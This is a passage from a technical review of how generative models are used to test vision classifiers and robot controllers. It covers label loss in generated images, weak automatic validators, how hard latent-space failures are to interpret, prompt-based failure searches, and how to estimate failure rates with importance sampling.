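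For the two ImageNet classes, which are closest to what a robot's camera sees, people accepted 346 of 383 images, but 146 of those no longer showed the class the tester had asked for. Better image quality had mostly solved the problem of unrecognizable pictures, but not the oracle problem of knowing the correct label for each image.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, from January 2026, describes HyNeA, the newest tool in this line, which is designed to reduce label loss. HyNeA attaches an auxiliary network to a diffusion model and trains that network afresh for each test image. The training pushes the classifier's prediction toward a chosen wrong class and penalizes pixel differences from the starting image. The classifier mislabeled every resulting ImageNet picture, and raters still saw the original class in 79 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for GIFTBench,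 the diffusion tool from the 2024 benchmark, and 29 percent for Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN latents.

The improvement over Mimicry is large, but the comparison with GIFTBench is weakly supported. About 20 people rated the pictures in two batches, each with ten pictures from HyNeA and two from GIFTBench, so HyNeA's 79 percent is based on 20 pictures and GIFTBench's 46 percent on only four. The raters' agreement was also only fair, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

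Editing real photographs seems to preserve labels better still. People checked a random sample of 300 ImageNet pictures edited with *DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that uses language and diffusion models to alter existing images, and found one lost label. However, that sample came from all the edited images, and lost labels will be concentrated among the failures. In driving scenes, the edits preserved the road in 92 of 93 cases, the vehicles in all 24, and the pedestrians in 11 of 13. The pedestrian sample is small, but pedestrians matter most at a crossing. If an edit removes the pedestrian and the robot correctly drives on, the test still records a failure.

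### Why automatic validators accept bad pictures

Because human checking is slow and costs money, researchers have tried to automate it. The two validators in Riccio and Tonella's study both rely on a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The validator looks at the VAE's reconstruction error,

$$r(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. It accepts the picture if the error is below a threshold. One of the two, SelfOracle, works this way and sets the threshold from the errors on training images. The other, DAIV, uses a probabilistic version of the error and chooses the threshold that best separates the training dataset from some unrelated one.

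*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces DAIV. With digits as the valid images and pictures of clothes as the invalid ones, DAIV missed only 1.42 percent of the clothes. With house numbers and photographs of animals and vehicles, it missed 6.19 percent of the photographs. But a generator trained on house numbers doesn't produce photographs of animals or vehicles, so these rates may not show how often DAIV would miss the invalid images that a generator does produce.

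Generated pictures were much harder. Across MNIST and ImageNet, people agreed in rejecting 25 images, but both validators accepted all 25. DAIV also rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people had accepted. Real MNIST digits have a pure black background, and DeepXplore's changes often turned the background slightly gray.

The study's summary figure, 78 percent agreement with people, overstates how useful the validators were for filtering these images. Most of the test images were valid, and a rule that accepts every image would have done at least as well. Based on the published counts, that rule would have scored 96 percent on MNIST, where DAIV scored 67 and SelfOracle 83. On house numbers it would have scored 81 percent, against 70 for DAIV and 76 for SelfOracle, and on ImageNet it would have tied with both.

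Dola and colleagues had earlier used the validator DAIV to estimate that 42 percent of the images from three pixel-based tools were invalid, including more than a third of DLFuzz's images for three of their four digit classifiers. But Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz digits on which they agreed, while DAIV rejected 59 of them. Many of the DLFuzz digits that DAIV counted as invalid in the earlier study were therefore probably valid.

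The validators fail on rich datasets because they rely on reconstruction error, which adds up pixel by pixel. To reconstruct ImageNet photographs, a VAE has to encode fur, brick, grass and edges wherever they occur in the frame. A picture made of these familiar patches therefore gets a low error even if the patches don't form an object. Both validators accepted one of SINVAD's ImageNet pictures that people saw as an incoherent patch of disparate elements. A generator trained on the same photographs has learned the same textures, so a reconstruction check tends to miss its worst pictures.

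Using a second dataset to set the threshold doesn't necessarily help. For ImageNet, the researchers set DAIV's threshold using celebrity faces, but the VAE also reconstructed many faces well, and no threshold cleanly separated them from ImageNet images. Dola and colleagues knew that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can have a related problem, assigning higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They chose datasets that avoid this.

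Even a perfect check of this kind would not test whether the image matches its label. A clean image of a 6 is easy to reconstruct, so it would pass even if the tester had asked for a 5. Checks of similarity to the starting image also let bad images through, as happened in the truncation experiments by Merabishvili and colleagues.

A newer validator, described in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), combines thirteen image measures, including reconstruction error, and uses active learning, in which people label selected examples for the validator to learn from. Another option is to ask a vision-language model what the picture shows. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, such automatic judgments matched the majority answer of human annotators on 95.3 percent of 365 questions about generated pictures. On 117 questions that depend on particular evidence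 in the picture, agreement rose from 68.4 percent when the model answered directly to 91.5 percent when it had to ground its answer in that evidence.

These results are far better than anything the VAE validators achieved, and they make automatic label checks worth using. But the pictures came from ordinary use of image generators, not from a search for images that confuse a vision model. An accuracy of 95 percent may also be too low when genuine failures are rare. Of the 95 failures logged for diffusion on house numbers, four were genuine. A checker that is right 95 percent of the time on both genuine and false failures would keep about 3.8 genuine ones and 4.6 false ones, so fewer than half of the pictures it kept would be genuine failures.

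### Asking other classifiers

A tester can also run several classifiers on each picture and keep only the pictures that all of them misclassify. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the *ImageNet-D* test set this way. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for objects in unusual settings or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool, and used the object named in the prompt as the correct label. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, was right on about 94 to 96 percent of the full pool. The researchers then kept only pictures that four models misclassified.

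Counting only failures that several classifiers share rules out those that depend on the quirks of a single classifier, but not those where the image doesn't match its prompt. If the prompt is for a ladle and the generator produces a spoon, four good classifiers will all label the image "spoon", and it will count as a shared failure.

Requiring several classifiers to fail on the same image can even increase the share of failures that come from images of the wrong object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 generated images show the wrong object, and that all four classifiers "fail" on those by naming the object actually shown. If one classifier misreads 5 percent of the 9,900 correct images, or 495, then images of the wrong object make up 17 percent of its failures. If all four misread the same 2 percent of correct images, or 198, then images of the wrong object make up 34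 percent of their shared failures.

Classifiers can also share a weakness to artifacts. Three of the four models in this case were versions of CLIP, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a genuine failure than agreement among four unrelated models would be. Zhang and colleagues found that adding more models to the filter made the remaining pictures harder for models outside the filter. This would happen if the filter selected genuinely hard pictures, but also if it selected more pictures that don't show the intended object or more pictures with artifacts.

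Because the generator could draw the wrong category, graduate students and then 679 online workers checked the images in ImageNet-D. The final set has 4,835 pictures. Workers could accept a picture if they recognized the object or if the object could serve the purpose of the named category, so a strange utensil that could do a ladle's job would pass as a ladle. Apart from this weakness, the human checks make ImageNet-D's failures credible. Another safeguard is to look for real photographs that match the failure, for instance by web search.

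### Keeping the object and redrawing the scene

The label is more likely to be correct if the generator doesn't change the labelled object. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, kept the car in a photograph and had a diffusion model redraw everything around it. At each denoising step, they adjusted the result to increase the error of an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture. Since the car's pixels stay the same, a detector that finds no car has made a mistake.

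Failures occurred in 6.58 percent of the generated images, probably five of 76, since the researchers tabulated similarity measures for 76 images. With so few images, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3 to 15 percent. The rate also covers only images that the method had steered toward failure.

With this method, the right answer is known for the car but not for the rest of the scene. In a separate set of 81 failure images, the researchers counted 27 cases where the detector reported an object they considered absent. The generator had drawn those backgrounds, and some of its pictures contained odd objects, text or road markings. If it draws something that looks like a truck, a detector that reports a truck isn't clearly wrong. The unchanged car is also a limitation, because a car photographed in clear daylight keeps its daylight appearance in a night or fog scene, which no real camera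 would record.

One realism check measured how similar each generated picture was to the original photograph. Pictures that caused failures were about as similar to the original as those that didn't. This suggests that the failures weren't the most distorted pictures, but it can't show that the batch as a whole was realistic.

HyNeA's driving test is less protected against false failures because its generator can redraw the road users themselves. A search that lowers a detector's confidence in "car" can succeed by making the car look less like a car. HyNeA made a detector fail in every driving scene, but the human raters saw only ImageNet images, so they did not check whether the road users in those scenes were still recognizable.

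### When the right answer is a number

The delivery robot's choice between "go" and "wait" resembles a class label because the right answer stays the same under many small changes to the picture. The right steering command depends on a continuous state, such as the vehicle's position in its lane, so a small change to the picture can change it. For such tasks, Riccio and Tonella suggest counting a failure when the error exceeds a threshold. The tester then needs a correct value for every generated picture.

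Suppose the tester asks the generator for a road seen from a car at distance $s$ from the lane's center, but the picture $x$ actually shows the road from distance $s'$. Let $u(s)$ be the right steering command at distance $s$. Then

$$|h(x) - u(s)| \;\le\; |h(x) - u(s')| + |u(s') - u(s)|.$$

The left side is the error that the test records. On the right, the first term is the controller's genuine error, and the second is the error the generator adds by drawing the lane in the wrong place.

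Suppose, for illustration, that the correct steering command changes by 10 degrees for each meter the lane shifts sideways, and that the tester counts any error above 2 degrees as a failure. If the generator draws the lane 25 centimeters too far to one side, a flawless controller gets a logged error of 2.5 degrees and is counted as failing. A search that maximizes logged error will favor such shifts, because they raise the error just as confusing the controller does.

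Human assessors can tell whether a picture shows a 5, but hardly anyone could notice from a single frame that the car is 25 centimeters from where the test assumes it is. The picture may look entirely realistic and still have the wrong label.

The tester therefore has to measure the position shown in the picture, for example with a lane detector or with a validator that compares the road's shape before and after the change. If the measurement guarantees that this position is within 5 centimeters of the one requested, the generator accounts for at most half a degree of the error, and any logged error above 2.5 degrees is a genuine failure. But a lane detector is also a vision system, so the artifacts that cause errors in the controller may cause errors in the detector too.

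## Why is it hard to say what a latent-space failure means?

Suppose a search finds a realistic image in which people agree the signal is red, but the delivery robot's controller outputs "go". The tester now has one image and the 512 numbers that produced it. The engineer who has to repair the controller needs a description of when it fails, such as "it misreads the signal at night when a lit advertisement stands behind it".

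A failure is interpretable if a person can state its condition in words, reproduce it in new cases that fit those words, and use the condition to fix something, for example by collecting training images of it. "Fails on wet roads at dusk" would qualify if it turned out to be true. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, give a way to check. If $h$ is the system under test, $y$ the correct label and $c$ the description, then $c$ describes a failure when

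$$P\big(h(x) \neq y \mid c, y\big) > P\big(h(x) \neq y \mid y\big).$$

In words, new images of $y$ that fit the description must cause more errors than images of $y$ in general.

A single odd picture isn't enough to run this check, because it doesn't show which of its features belong in $c$. The 512 numbers reproduce that picture exactly, but a photographer couldn't use them to find more scenes near it in latent space.

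### Why the numbers have no fixed meaning

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect each latent number to control one thing, with number 17 setting the darkness, say, and number 203 the brightness of the advertisement. If each number did, the tester could read the condition off the failing latents.

Take a generator $G$ with only two latent numbers, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The first, $z_1$, controls darkness and the second, $z_2$, controls the advertisement. Now rotate the latent by 45 degrees:

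$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two new numbers are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so they are independent. Each has mean zero and variance one, so the rotated latent follows the same prior as the original.

A second generator $G'$ could undo the rotation and then draw the picture as $G$ would. Given random latents from the prior, $G'$ produces pictures with the same distribution as those of $G$. But its numbers mean something else. Raising $z_1'$ by one unit raises both the darkness and the advertisement by about 0.71, and no single number controls either of them. Training that scores a generator only by the distribution of its pictures therefore scores $G$ and $G'$ equally.

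The same works for any number of latents, because rotating a Gaussian with covariance $I$ by a matrix $R$ gives covariance $R I R^{\top} = I$. With 512 latents, a typical rotation spreads darkness over all of them, each with a weight of around 0.04. Darkness is still a direction in the latent space, and a tester who knew the direction could use it, but they couldn't pick it out from the infinitely many others using the pictures alone.

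Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any prior with at least two independent latent numbers, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps of the latent space onto itself that leave the prior unchanged while making every new number depend on every old one. This covers uniform priors, where a plain rotation would push some latents out of the allowed range. The maps can be curved, so darkness in the scrambled generator might not follow a straight line.

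The theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and real images could have enough structure to favor good axes in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods designed to give each latent number its own meaning. The datasets were simple, mostly small shapes and rendered objects. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the numbers separated the true factors. Method and settings together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. Even with the best method and settings, a tester could get usable axes from one run and not from the next, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell which run was good without labels. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that models that do well on one standard score don't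 always do well on another.

Avoiding the theorem requires assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues suggest using some labels, information about which images belong together, the order of video frames, or interaction with the scene. For the delivery robot, one could photograph each crossing by day and by night, and train the generator so that as few latent numbers as possible differ within a pair. This would favor $G$, because in $G'$ both numbers change when the darkness changes. But somebody would have to think of day and night before taking the photographs. Video requires less foresight, though a person would still have to find out what each resulting number controls.

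### Naming directions and clusters afterwards

Another approach is to accept whatever latent space the generator has, find where the failures lie in it, and then look at the pictures.

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, looked for directions in a generator's latent space that lower a classifier's confidence. Their generator, StyleGAN2, converts its latent into a long list of style values that scale the features in each layer. These values tend to correspond to visible attributes better than the original latent numbers do. The training data was MNIST, with blur and noise added to half of the digits. For many generated digits, they computed how fast the classifier's score for the true class fell as each style value changed, and ranked the values by the average. Then they took an average digit and changed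 one top-ranked value at a time until the classifier's confidence dropped to 0.5.

After looking at the results, the researchers described three of the top ten directions as adding noise, three as deforming the digit, three as covering part of it and one as making it fainter. These descriptions are sensible, and a fixed list of corruptions such as noise and blur would not have included the shape changes. However, they are the researchers' own readings of a few rows of pictures. Three directions share the name "noise", which doesn't distinguish them. None of the ten names mentions blur, although the researchers had blurred half of the data. The classifier may tolerate blur, or blur may have been mixed into directions with other names. Nobody asked a second group of people to name the directions independently, which would have been an easy check.

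A person can learn more from a cluster of failures than from one picture, because the pictures in a cluster should have something in common. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) trained a conditional VAE on 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs. The tester chooses the type of sign, and 16 latent numbers control the rest, such as brightness and size. Gradient search produced failures in 75.9 percent of cases, compared with 7.8 percent for random latents, though the study did not have people check whether the signs were still legible. A clustering program then grouped the failing latents.

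To test whether a cluster can reveal a real fault, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier with wrong labels on images with a bright border, which made up about a tenth of the training set. They also averaged the latents of generated images with bright borders to get a reference point for the fault. For the "no passing" sign, one cluster of 385 failures from the faulty classifier was 0.41 from this point, while all clusters from the original classifier were more than 1.09 away. The decoded center of the close cluster showed a sign with bright surroundings.

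This is better evidence than the named directions, because the answer was fixed in advance. But computing the reference point requires knowing the fault, so the distance only helps someone who already knows it. A tester who doesn't know the fault has only the decoded picture and has to guess that the border matters. Speth and colleagues give no such description for the three clusters they found in the original classifier, which had no planted fault.

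The distances also depend on the choice of axes. Speth and colleagues measured distance as the largest difference in any one of the 16 numbers. Two cluster centers at a Euclidean distance of 1 would score 1 if they differ in a single number and 0.25 if the difference is spread evenly over all 16. A rotation can turn one case into the other without changing any picture. A second measure gave similar results, so the finding probably holds, but a figure like 0.41 means little on its own.

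The method is also limited to images the VAE can generate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, every reconstruction was blurred, so the researchers couldn't test a classifier. A more modern generator would remove that obstacle, but someone would still have to look at the images and name the failure. Chen's tool, described earlier, uses a vision-language model for this step, but the name it produces is still a guess until new images confirm it.

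### Reading a variable is easier than setting it

A tester with labels could train a probe, a small model that predicts a named variable such as darkness from the latent. If the probe works, the variable is decodable, and the tester can report that most of the failing latents represent dark scenes. That is only a correlation, because the dark scenes may also have had more advertisements. To find out whether darkness causes the failure, the variable must also be editable, so that the tester can change only the darkness and run the controller again.

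A probe may accurately read an image's darkness along some direction in latent space, but pushing the latent along that direction won't necessarily darken the image. That depends on whether the generator uses the direction to produce the image, which the probe's accuracy doesn't show.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, October 2026) measured the gap in a test world called Rayworld, where two discs move in straight lines across a flat area. An observer sees them through a fan of 128 rays, so each frame is a row of 128 pixels. A transformer with about 25 million parameters learned to predict the next frame from the previous ones, without being given the discs' positions. "Latent" here refers to the network's internal activations rather than a random input, but the question is still how to change a scene by changing hidden numbers.

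Linear probes recovered the discs' positions and velocities with a skill of 0.87, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The researchers then asked the network for a frame in which one disc had jumped somewhere else. They made the smallest change to the latent $z$ that brings the probe's reading to the target state $s^*$,

$$z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\big(s^* - (Wz + b)\big),$$

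where $Wz + b$ is the probe, $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, and $\alpha = 1$ hits the target exactly. They scored the predicted frame on the pixels that the jump should change:

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction's distance from the frame without the jump, and $d_{\text{new}}$ is its distance from the frame with the jump. The index ranges from −1, when the edit has no effect, to +1, when it works perfectly.

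The best setting raised the index from −0.93 with no edit to −0.10, so the edit disturbed the old picture but didn't produce the new one. The error over the whole frame fell by only 4 percent. Following the gradient of a more flexible probe did no better, at −0.16.

Probe results call for caution partly because a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. With the flexible probe, an untrained network scored 0.945 and the trained one 0.973. Most of the information was already in the frames, and the probe extracted it.

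Steering along probes works in some cases. The researchers trained the same kind of network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the linear probe's edits scored +0.82. They then removed the rule by which tokens change color, so each square always ended up with the same color. Probes read this board perfectly, but steering scored −0.95. Color was the hardest variable to set even though it was the easiest to read, because the network did not need to represent color separately from the square.

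Brodjian and colleagues also trained an inverse map, from the simulator's state to the latent. Given the desired positions and velocities, it produces a full set of activations for one layer, which replaces the old ones. In Rayworld it scored +0.59, meaning its prediction was about four times closer to the frame with the jump than to the frame without it. So some activations do make the network draw the moved disc, and the scene can be controlled even though the probes failed. The map also did more than look up similar training examples, since averaging the activations of the ten nearest training states scored only +0.33.

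The map works well only from the third of the eight blocks onward, at about the depth where a rough version of the next frame appears in the activations. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the map edits this rough frame. Its success therefore does not show that the network stores the disc's position as a variable. The effect is also brief. In a test on 32 cases, the index fell from +0.61 to −0.63 one step later, because the network reads the earlier frames again and they still show the disc on its old path. Rewriting the whole history makes the edit last, but the researchers could compute that history only because Rayworld's motion runs equally well backward.

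For a tester, the larger drawback is that training the map took about 1.2 million pairs of activations and known simulator states. Anyone who has those pairs already has a simulator with named variables, and a learned generator was attractive partly because nobody had to define the variables. In a street scene, the named variables would also omit many details, such as what the advertisement shows, and replacing all the activations in a layer would probably replace those details too.

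Training can make a network easier to steer. In a version with eight rays, the linear probe's score rose from +0.21 to +0.55 when the researchers changed the viewpoint from frame to frame. The gain was smaller with 128 rays. These results show that a good probe score is no evidence of control, but they come from one small architecture in two toy worlds, so we can't infer from them how editable a large video generator is.

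### Searching over words

A text-to-image generator has named controls. It is trained on images paired with captions, and captions are the kind of extra information that the theorem of Locatello and colleagues requires. If the tester searches over descriptions instead of latents, each failure is paired with the description that produced it.

Wiles and colleagues built such a search for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. The text-to-image model Imagen generated many pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". A captioning model, Flamingo, described the pictures that the classifier got wrong. One caption mentioned a blurred background, a fly in focus, a yellow flower and a green background. The program generated new pictures for each part of the caption separately, measured the error rate, and tried dropping adjectives such as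 "yellow". This reduced the caption to "it is on a flower".

| Class | Added description | Errors without it | Errors with it | Chosen wrong answer | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | the background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | it is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | it is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

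These descriptions pass the check from the start of the section, at least for Imagen's pictures. They also suggest that the classifier fails because it relies on the flower or the net rather than the animal. The researchers still chose by hand which wrong answers to pursue.

The failures might have been peculiar to Imagen, so the researchers repeated the test with another generator, DALL·E 2. Adding the flower to the prompt raised the number of flies labeled "bee" from zero to nine out of 30. They also collected 30 real photographs from each of four Google Images searches. Adding "on flower" to the search raised the number of bee errors from zero to two, and adding "in net" raised the number of chainlink-fence errors from zero to four. These changes are in the expected direction, but the samples are small. If the added words made no difference, both bee errors would still fall in the flower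 group about one time in four, and all four fence errors in the net group about one time in 18. Collecting a few hundred photographs per search would have taken little effort compared with generating the 9.1 million images that the researchers made for the plain cat prompt alone.

### When an edit changes more than the words say

Describing a change in a text prompt doesn't guarantee that only that thing changes in the image. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a classifier trained on ImageNet recognized only 2 percent of the resulting images. Grass could be the cause, but so could anything else that changed along with it.

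ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion draws almost only empty ones, with or without grass. The researchers therefore used textual inversion, which keeps the generator fixed and learns a new "word" from example images. They learned one from ImageNet's plates and replaced "plate" with it in the prompt. With this word, moving the plates to the grass lowered the accuracy only from 90 to 75 percent, while asking for empty plates lowered it to 6 percent. The researchers then photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the problem.

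A robotics team could do the same with frames from its own cameras, so that "crossing" means the crossings its robots use. But "at night" may still bring wet roads, fewer pedestrians and more lit windows, because these tend to appear together in photographs taken at night. The tester can partly control for this by generating each change separately, as Vendrow and colleagues did with the empty plates, but only after noticing it.

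The generator may also ignore part of the prompt. Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to discard pictures that seemed to lack the object or the requested change. For "in the water", 60 percent of the pictures passed this filter, compared with 93 percent for the plain prompt. In a study with online workers, people were more likely to see both the object and the change in pictures that passed the filter than in unfiltered ones.

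Once the conditions have names, testers can compare many systems on them. Vendrow and colleagues did this for 23 conditions and found that classifiers with better ordinary accuracy also tended to do better when the background changed, but much less so when the lighting changed. A company that picks its vision model by overall accuracy might therefore gain little at night, which testers could not have learned from a set of failing latents.

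### Named failures for a robot arm

To test a description of a robot's failure, researchers have to let the robot act, which is slow. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2026) looks for conditions under which a trained robot arm fails at tasks such as lifting a cube. It reduces the number of trials by searching a space built from images and words.

The team first runs a robot arm under a set of named changes, such as "change object to red cube", and records each success or failure. A network turns the camera image and the text into a list of 512 numbers, trained so that cases with the same outcome lie close together. A second program then learns to move through this space toward failures. Many points in the space don't correspond to anything physically possible, so the program replaces each point it picks with the nearest recorded case and uses that case's outcome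 as its reward. The robot doesn't have to move during this search, and every case the program selects has a name.

Given one success and one failure, the method ranked them correctly 80.7 percent of the time on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best vision-language model in the comparison, GPT-4o with five examples, reached 54.3 percent, though the models compared are now old. Sagar and colleagues report finding up to 23 percent more distinct vulnerabilities than such models. In four simulated tasks, the method's accuracy on changes left out of its training was between 61 and 80 percent. With a real arm, it put four objects in the right order of difficulty, including a piece of bread it had no record of. That is encouraging, but a random order would be right one time in 24.

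RoboMD also tests whether the named failures help with repairs, which the image studies mostly don't. In the cube-lifting task, the arm's accuracy across the tested changes was 67.9 percent. Extra training on the three failures the method ranked highest raised it to 92.8 percent. The same amount of data on three failures chosen without the ranking gave 75.4 percent, and seven times as much data, covering all the failures, gave 85.5 percent.

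The gain over the arm's original 67.9 percent is large, but the seven-point lead over "all failures" could partly be luck, because one more failure can move the result by 16 points. Training on five failures gave 81.3 percent, while training on six gave 64.8, which is worse than no extra training.

### Failures that nobody has named

RoboMD's 21 named changes for the cube task cover the colors of the cube, table and robot, the sizes of the cube and table, and the lighting. The researchers chose them based on what they already knew about how these systems fail. The method can estimate the risk of a change close to these, such as a new table color, but it is of little use for a slipped camera or a reflection in a metal tray unless someone adds them to the list. Starship could name the advertisement and the alignment of the signals after the Tallinn incident, but it is less clear that anyone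 would have listed that alignment beforehand.

An automatic captioner reduces the dependence on a list, but it can describe only what the generator drew. Wiles and colleagues' search found that green backgrounds raise the error rate for Persian cats to 0.64 percent. When a person tried "it is walking in the snow", the rate was 8.15 percent, nearly 13 times higher. The search missed this condition, presumably because a generator prompted for a Persian cat seldom puts it in snow.

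Some failures are also hard to describe even when they are easy to see. The classifier mistook one generated crayfish for a chainlink fence. The image's caption accurately mentioned the crayfish's color, its two antennae and that it faced the camera, but this wasn't enough to recreate the failure. Wiles and colleagues write that the cause was obvious to them as soon as they looked at the picture, but that they found it hard to put into a short caption.

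## What does a failure rate measured on generated images tell us?

A tester who can't describe a failure in words may still want to know how often the controller fails. The tester can easily generate a million images, count the failures on them, and get a rate with a very small margin of error. But that rate is $P_G$ from the first section, and the company needs the rate under the operating distribution.

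Let $p_g(x)$ be the generator's distribution of images, $p_r(x)$ the operating distribution, and $F$ the set of images on which the controller fails. The two rates are then

$$P_G = \Pr_{x \sim p_g}(x \in F), \qquad P_R = \Pr_{x \sim p_r}(x \in F).$$

### How far apart the two rates can be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one set of images:

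$$\mathrm{TV}(p_r, p_g) = \sup_A \lvert p_r(A) - p_g(A) \rvert.$$

Since $F$ is one of these sets, it follows that

$$\lvert P_R - P_G \rvert \le \mathrm{TV}(p_r, p_g).$$

This bound is too loose to be useful for rare failures. Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the controller fails on one image in 10,000, a rate of 0.0001. The bound then allows $P_G$ to be anywhere from 0 to 0.0501, and that upper limit is about 500 times the true rate. A tester who measures a rate of 0.0001 on generated images can conclude only that the true rate is at most about 0.05.

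Even a distance of 0.05 is far too optimistic. When real and generated images are equally common, a program that tries to tell them apart can achieve an accuracy of at most $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$. At a distance of 0.05 that is 52.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, trained a network that told them apart almost perfectly for four current image generators. The distance is therefore close to 1, and the bound rules out almost nothing.

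The bound covers the worst case, but a quite ordinary gap can also do a lot of damage. Suppose that 0.5 percent of the images the robot meets show a red signal in front of a lit advertisement at night. The controller fails on 20 percent of these and on 0.01 percent of everything else, so

$$P_R = 0.005 \times 0.20 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011.$$

A generator that never draws the advertisement but is otherwise perfect would give $P_G = 0.0001$. Images with the advertisement add 0.1 percentage points to the true failure rate, about nine tenths of the total, and the test misses all of this even though the two distributions are only 0.005 apart.

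Generating more images doesn't help. A million images would produce about 100 failures and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.008 to 0.012 percent. The true rate of 0.11 percent is far outside this interval because the interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from the generator.

Artifacts can also cause the opposite error by inflating $P_G$. A setting such as truncation changes $p_g$, and therefore the measured rate, even though the controller stays the same.

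### Correcting for the search

Estimating even $P_G$ takes many images when failures are rare. With $N$ random images and a failure rate $P$, the standard error as a fraction of $P$ is $\sqrt{(1-P)/(NP)}$. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, reducing the standard error to 10 percent of that rate takes about a million images. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that plain random sampling may need billions of runs when the rate is near one in a billion.

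Importance sampling reduces this cost. The tester draws latents from a proposal distribution $q(z)$ that favors failures, then weights each result to undo the favoring. With $p(z)$ as the latent prior,

$$P_G = \int \mathbf{1}\{h(G(z)) \text{ fails}\}\, p(z)\, dz = \int \mathbf{1}\{h(G(z)) \text{ fails}\}\, \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\, q(z)\, dz.$$

The last integral is an average over draws from $q$, so the tester can estimate it by

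$$\hat{P}_G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{h(G(z_i)) \text{ fails}\}\, \frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}, \qquad z_i \sim q.$$

This estimate is right on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure that the prior can produce.

Suppose the controller fails whenever one latent coordinate $u$ exceeds 4, which happens in 0.0032 percent of random draws. The tester instead draws $u$ from a Gaussian centered at 4, so half of the images are failures. Each image gets the weight $e^{8-4u}$, which is about 0.0003 at $u = 4$ and 0.000006 at $u = 5$. The weighted failure rate is then 0.0032 percent again instead of 50 percent. Estimating it with a standard error of 10 percent of its value takes about 450 images, compared with about three million for plain sampling.

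To compute the weights, the tester must know $q$. The latents a hill climb visits don't come from any known distribution, but the tester can place a Gaussian around the failures the climb found and draw new latents from it.

Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, unless the proposal is very well designed. If a latent has 512 numbers and the proposal is 10 percent too wide in every coordinate, 10,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about four ordinary ones by the usual measure of effective sample size.

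When importance sampling works, it removes the bias that the search introduced and gives an average under $p(z)$, which is an average over images from $P_G$. It does not correct for differences between $P_G$ and the real city. If the generator never produces a lit advertisement, no choice of $q$ will add one.

In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on three simulated vehicles. Their flows modeled each vehicle's state rather than images. The state was a list of 3 to 12 numbers, such as position and speed. They used the cross-entropy method, which moves the proposal toward the failures over several rounds. They ran it in the flow's latent space and directly on the states, then compared the estimates with failure rates from a million or more plain simulator runs.

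| Simulated system | Reference failure rate | Error in latent space | Error on states directly | Samples, latent / direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (3 numbers) | 0.72% | +48.0% ± 7.5 | −53.9% ± 27.2 | 4,560 / 11,040 |
| Drifting race car (8 numbers) | 0.62% | −4.0% ± 1.1 | −1.0% ± 66.1 | 29,900 / 34,200 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground (12 numbers) | 0.43% | −61.5% ± 0.1 | −100.0% ± 0.0 | 300,000 / 895,000 |

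The errors are relative to the reference rate, and the figures after ± show the spread over repeated runs. Latent sampling was more consistent and needed fewer samples, but it wasn't always more accurate. On the wheeled robot, a method that worked directly on the states came within 6 percent of the reference rate on average.

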